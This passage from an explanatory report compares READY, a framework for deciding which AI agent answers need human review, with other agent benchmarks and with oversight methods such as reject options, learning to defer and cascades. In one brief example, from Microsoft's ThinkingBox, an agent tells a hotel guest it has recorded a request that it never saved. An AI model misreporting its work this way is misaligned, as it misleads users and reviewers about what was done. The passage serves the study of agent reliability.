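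The error affects the argument because, according to the table, the stricter rule narrows the difference between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 from 9.6 points to 5.3, which somewhat weakens the main example. Scale Labs' page for Chatrath and colleagues' paper, dated 4 September, repeats the original comparison without a correction.

### Newer models

AI companies have since released several stronger models that are not in the READY results. In October, Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* included results on other tests for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. On 19 November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, a benchmark of financial analysts' tasks, followed by Gemini 4 Neon and Opus 5.5. However, Opus 5, which the READY study included, still led three of Scale Labs' software leaderboards in October.

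Scale Labs has added three models to the calculator that are not in the paper: gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Muse Glimmer 30B. At the 85% target, all three need review in 80% to 92% of cases, so they are a poor guide to the strongest new models.

A better model could make the 76% target irrelevant. If a system were right on at least 81% of the development cases, about five points more than the best so far, the search would accept all its answers without review, regardless of its confidence. Comparing such systems would require higher targets, where the choice of selection margin and the assumed accuracy of the reviewers matter more.

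### Outside reactions

No independent replication or detailed critique of READY seems to have appeared yet. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since running GPT-5.5 on all 750 cases would cost about $1,100 at the published average of $1.51 per case.

Access to the data is a bigger problem, because outside researchers need the patient records and the reference verdicts. In August, Chatrath and colleagues wrote that Pacific AI would soon host the patient-linked files as part of MedHELM, a collection of medical benchmarks. With those files, another team could calculate a review rate for a newer model or rerun Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 to check the main comparison.

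## How READY differs from other measures of agent performance

Other measures of AI agents answer different questions from READY's, and an organisation choosing an agent may need more than one of the answers.

### Work as good as a professional's

The *Remote Labor Index* measures how often an agent completes a freelance project well enough that a paying client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, developed it with Scale Labs. The 240 projects come from professional freelancers and include architecture, 3D models, video and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $632.60. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

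The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best score is now 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

An automation rate of 41% doesn't account for the cost of checking which projects the agent completed successfully. Suppose a client gives 100 average projects to an agent with this rate, at an assumed $30 per attempt, pays $50 to check each result, and hires freelancers to redo the 59 failures. The total is about $45,300, compared with $63,260 for using freelancers throughout. If each check costs more than about $229, using only freelancers would be cheaper. An agent that could reliably flag its own failures would make many of these checks unnecessary, but the index doesn't measure that ability.

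OpenAI's *GDPval* also compares agents with professionals, on tasks from 44 occupations. At its launch, experts in blind tests rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as a human expert's on 47.6% of 220 tasks, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). The best model later reached about 74%. There may be no newer figure for OpenAI's own models, since the company reported no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

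GDPval compares an agent's work with an expert's, so a score of 74% doesn't mean that 74% of the work is safe to accept without review. A report judged better than the expert's may still contain a serious mistake, and some reports judged worse may be good enough to use.

### Succeeding every time

*Pass^k* is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks in a benchmark. It comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer while following a company's policies.

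An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on each of two tasks has a pass^3 of 0.75³, or 42%. An agent that always succeeds on one task and succeeds half the time on the other also averages 75%, but its pass^3 is (1 + 0.5³) / 2, or 56%.

Microsoft's ThinkingBox applies this measure to 507 business tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. Every run starts from the same records, and a simulated user gives some details only if the agent asks. The agent passes only if the final database records are right and it has changed nothing else. On 30 tasks, its last message must also meet requirements such as disclosing that a request is not guaranteed.

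Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and tells the guest it has added the request, but the field in the database is still empty. A human reviewer who read only the conversation would approve the agent's work.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with 20 runs per task. Claude Opus 5 had the highest single-run success rate, at 66.5%, and passed all 20 runs on 47.5% of tasks. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would pass all 20 runs on only 0.03% of them. Its failures were therefore concentrated in the other half or so of the tasks, where it succeeded in about 36% of runs. The open-weight Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of single runs but passed all 20 on only 17.6% of tasks.

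An organisation normally handles each customer's request once, so pass^k does not directly measure how many requests go wrong. In Microsoft's earlier results, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 both succeeded in about 38% of runs, but Opus passed all 20 runs on 13.8% of tasks and Kimi did so on 3.2%. Either would fail about 620 of 1,000 similar requests, but Opus's result depends more on which task it gets, so its failures are easier to predict.

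READY's case study has no equivalent measure, because each system worked on each case once. The separate test of repeated runs, described earlier, covered only five systems and 148 cases.

### Several dimensions of reliability

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scores 15 agents on 12 metrics in four groups:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs turn out the same way
- predictability, or whether the agent's confidence matches its results
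- robustness, or whether it copes with technical faults and reworded instructions
- safety, or whether it avoids harmful actions and respects constraints

The top-ranked agent is 74.6% accurate and has an overall reliability of 0.87. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, ranks third with 0.85. The published figures show that the overall score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, so an agent's safety score doesn't affect its rank.

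The tracker uses "reliability" in a quite different sense from READY. It scores outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36 on that task, while one that always fails scores 1. The least accurate of the 15 agents succeeds 16.7% of the time, yet its outcome consistency is 0.80, close to the top-ranked agent's 0.83.

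Princeton's researchers conclude that reliability has improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy has climbed steadily. Part of this gap comes from the reliability formula, because an agent's score falls from 1 to 0 when it improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time.

The tracker also includes AUROC, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The most accurate agent has an AUROC of 0.54, tied for the lowest of the 15, which fits READY's argument that accurate agents can be poor at flagging their errors. Across all 15 agents, however, accuracy and AUROC have a correlation of about 0.5, compared with −0.12 in the READY study. A relationship is easier to see in the tracker because it covers a much wider range of accuracy. The 95% interval for the tracker's correlation runs from just above zero to about 0.8, so this is weak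 evidence that the two skills are related.

### Cost beside accuracy

*AI Agents That Matter*, a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues, recommended reporting cost and accuracy together. Chatrath and colleagues credit it with showing that benchmarks based only on accuracy can favour needlessly expensive agents.

Some newer benchmarks do this. Microsoft (2026) announced STATE-Bench in May, with tasks such as checking whether a customer is eligible for a change, calculating the fee, asking for confirmation and updating the booking. Its documentation lists the share of tasks that an agent completes in all five runs, a rating of the conversation, and the average cost per task. Microsoft calculates that cost from the amount of text the model processes and the price of processing it. The cost doesn't include staff time, so it stays the same even if an employee spends an hour reversing a wrong refund.

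READY's formula does include staff time, although its case study reports review rates instead of money.

### Where READY's central idea comes from

The idea of letting a system handle the cases it will probably get right and pass on the rest is much older than AI agents. Chatrath and colleagues trace it to Chow's *reject option*, under which a system declines to answer when the expected loss from error is greater than the loss from declining.

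The same reasoning works with a human reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes. Let p be the probability that the agent's answer is right and L the loss from a wrong answer. Accepting the answer costs (1 − p)L on average. A review costs k_h, plus (1 − a_h)L for the reviewer's own errors. Review is therefore worthwhile if:

p < a_h − k_h / L

If a review costs $25, reviewers are right 90% of the time and an error costs $150, the organisation should review any answer with less than a 73% chance of being right.

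READY uses a reliability target instead of a price per error, but each target implies a range of prices. In the earlier invented example of Agent A, the cheapest policy for a 90% target accepted 700 of 1,000 answers. Chow's reasoning leads to the same policy if an error costs between $93 and $200. Chow's rule requires knowing how often answers at each confidence level are right, while READY needs only a useful ranking of answers and a set of scored cases.

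Later research on *selective prediction* studied systems that answer some cases and abstain on others. READY's risk–coverage curve and AURC come from this work. That research focuses on the accuracy of the answers a system gives, so it usually doesn't account for what happens to the cases the system abstains on.

In *learning to defer*, a model either answers a case or passes it to a person or another decision-maker. Some versions train the model to complement that person. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of getting one case right and a reviewer has a 65% chance, while on a second case the agent has a 75% chance and the reviewer has a 95% chance. A confidence threshold would send the first case to review first, although review adds only five percentage points there and would add 20 on the second. A model that had learned where the reviewer does well would send the second case first.

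READY's framework allows such a policy, but the case study can't test one because it assumes the same reviewer success rate on every case. READY differs from selective prediction by including the reviewer's results in the calculation, but learning to defer also includes them.

A *cascade* applies the same idea to models, starting with a cheap one and calling a more expensive one when the first has low confidence. It could also reduce the running costs of a READY deployment. At its 76% threshold, GPT-5.6 Luna keeps 58.4% of cases. If GPT-5.5 handled the other 41.6%, the average running cost would be about $0.84 per case, compared with $1.51 for GPT-5.5 alone. A human would then review only the cases where GPT-5.5 also had low confidence. The researchers could calculate the cascade's reliability from their saved runs, since both models worked on the same cases.

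### What was already possible with statistical guarantees

Before READY, *distribution-free* methods already provided statistical guarantees for decisions about which answers to accept. These guarantees do not require the data to follow a particular pattern, such as a bell curve, but they hold only if new cases come from the same population as the test cases. Chatrath and colleagues mention these methods in one sentence, citing surveys by Angelopoulos and Bates and by Campos and colleagues.

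READY's held-out test doesn't assume a bell curve either, and its lower-bound formula would turn any such guarantee about accepted answers into one about the whole arrangement. The main difference is the order of the steps. Some distribution-free methods, including the SIFT approach described earlier, build the guarantee into the choice of threshold, so any threshold the organisation picks this way already has a guarantee. With READY, the organisation picks a threshold first and then tests it, and the threshold may fail, as happened with GLM-5.2.

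READY's contribution is mostly its combination of methods. It applies established statistics to an agent's work on a specific job, includes the reviewer and the costs in the measurement, and sets rules for when the result expires.

### Is READY the only framework with all six features?

Chatrath and colleagues rate READY and 11 other works or families of work on six features, and only READY gets full credit on all six. Some of their ratings follow.

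| | Executable tasks | Interaction | Reliability | Cost | Human oversight | Statistical qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| READY | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| GDPval | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| *AI Agents That Matter* | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Learning to defer | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
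| Cascades and model routing | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |

Several of these ratings are debatable. GDPval gets no credit for human oversight, although OpenAI analysed whether models paired with human oversight could do the tasks faster and more cheaply than experts alone. The comparison omits distribution-free methods, which would have earned credit for statistical qualification. It also leaves out STATE-Bench, which was released almost four months before READY and covers executable tasks, interaction, repeated success and cost.

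The reliability column mixes two meanings. It is defined as whether a method measures reliability against a target, but τ²-bench gets full credit even though it measures whether an agent succeeds repeatedly and sets no target. If repeated success is enough, READY's own case study doesn't measure reliability, because it ran each case only once.

The larger problem is that the researchers credit READY for everything its framework defines, but credit most of the other benchmarks for what they actually tested. READY's case study covers much less than its framework does.

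| Feature | What the framework defines | What the case study did |
|---|---|---|
| Executable tasks | Any workflow that agents can carry out in a test environment | 12,000 runs on clinical audits |
| Interaction | Users and supervisors who can step in during the work | None |
| Reliability | Success of agent and reviewers together | Measured for accepted answers, assumed for reviewed ones |
| Cost | Running costs plus human work | Review rates only |
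| Human oversight | Reviewers whose results are measured or assumed | Hypothetical reviewers, right 90% of the time |
| Statistical qualification | A confidence bound on held-out cases | Done, conditional on the assumed reviewers |

Based on what the researchers measured, READY deserves full credit only for executable tasks, and partial credit for reliability and statistical qualification because both depend on the assumed reviewers. No other method in the comparison is designed to cover all six features, so the claim is reasonable as a description of READY's design. But nobody has tested whether READY works better in practice than a combination of existing methods.

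### Using two measures together

A buyer could use repeated runs to find a promising oversight policy, then test it with READY. Suppose a hotel group receives 1,000 booking changes a week and is considering two agents that each succeed 80% of the time. It runs each agent 20 times on a sample of requests.

Agent C has an 80% chance of success on each request, so its pass^20 is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Agent D always succeeds on ordinary bookings and always fails on group bookings, which make up 20% of requests, so its pass^20 is 80%.

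The hotel group could have staff handle all group bookings. If they get 90% right, the results are as follows.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bookings done right by the agent | 640 of 800 | 800 of 800 |
| Group bookings done right by staff | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Total | 820 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 |

The amount of human work is the same, but with Agent D that work eliminates nearly all the errors. Staff can also take these requests before the agent changes the database, so they don't have to review a change after it has gone through.

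Real agents will rarely divide their successes and failures this neatly, and a pattern found in a small sample may be a coincidence. The hotel group should choose its routing rule before testing it on new requests, using its staff's actual results instead of the assumed 90%. If it preferred Agent C for other reasons, booking type would not help it route requests, and it would need a different signal, such as the agent's confidence or an automatic check of the final booking record.
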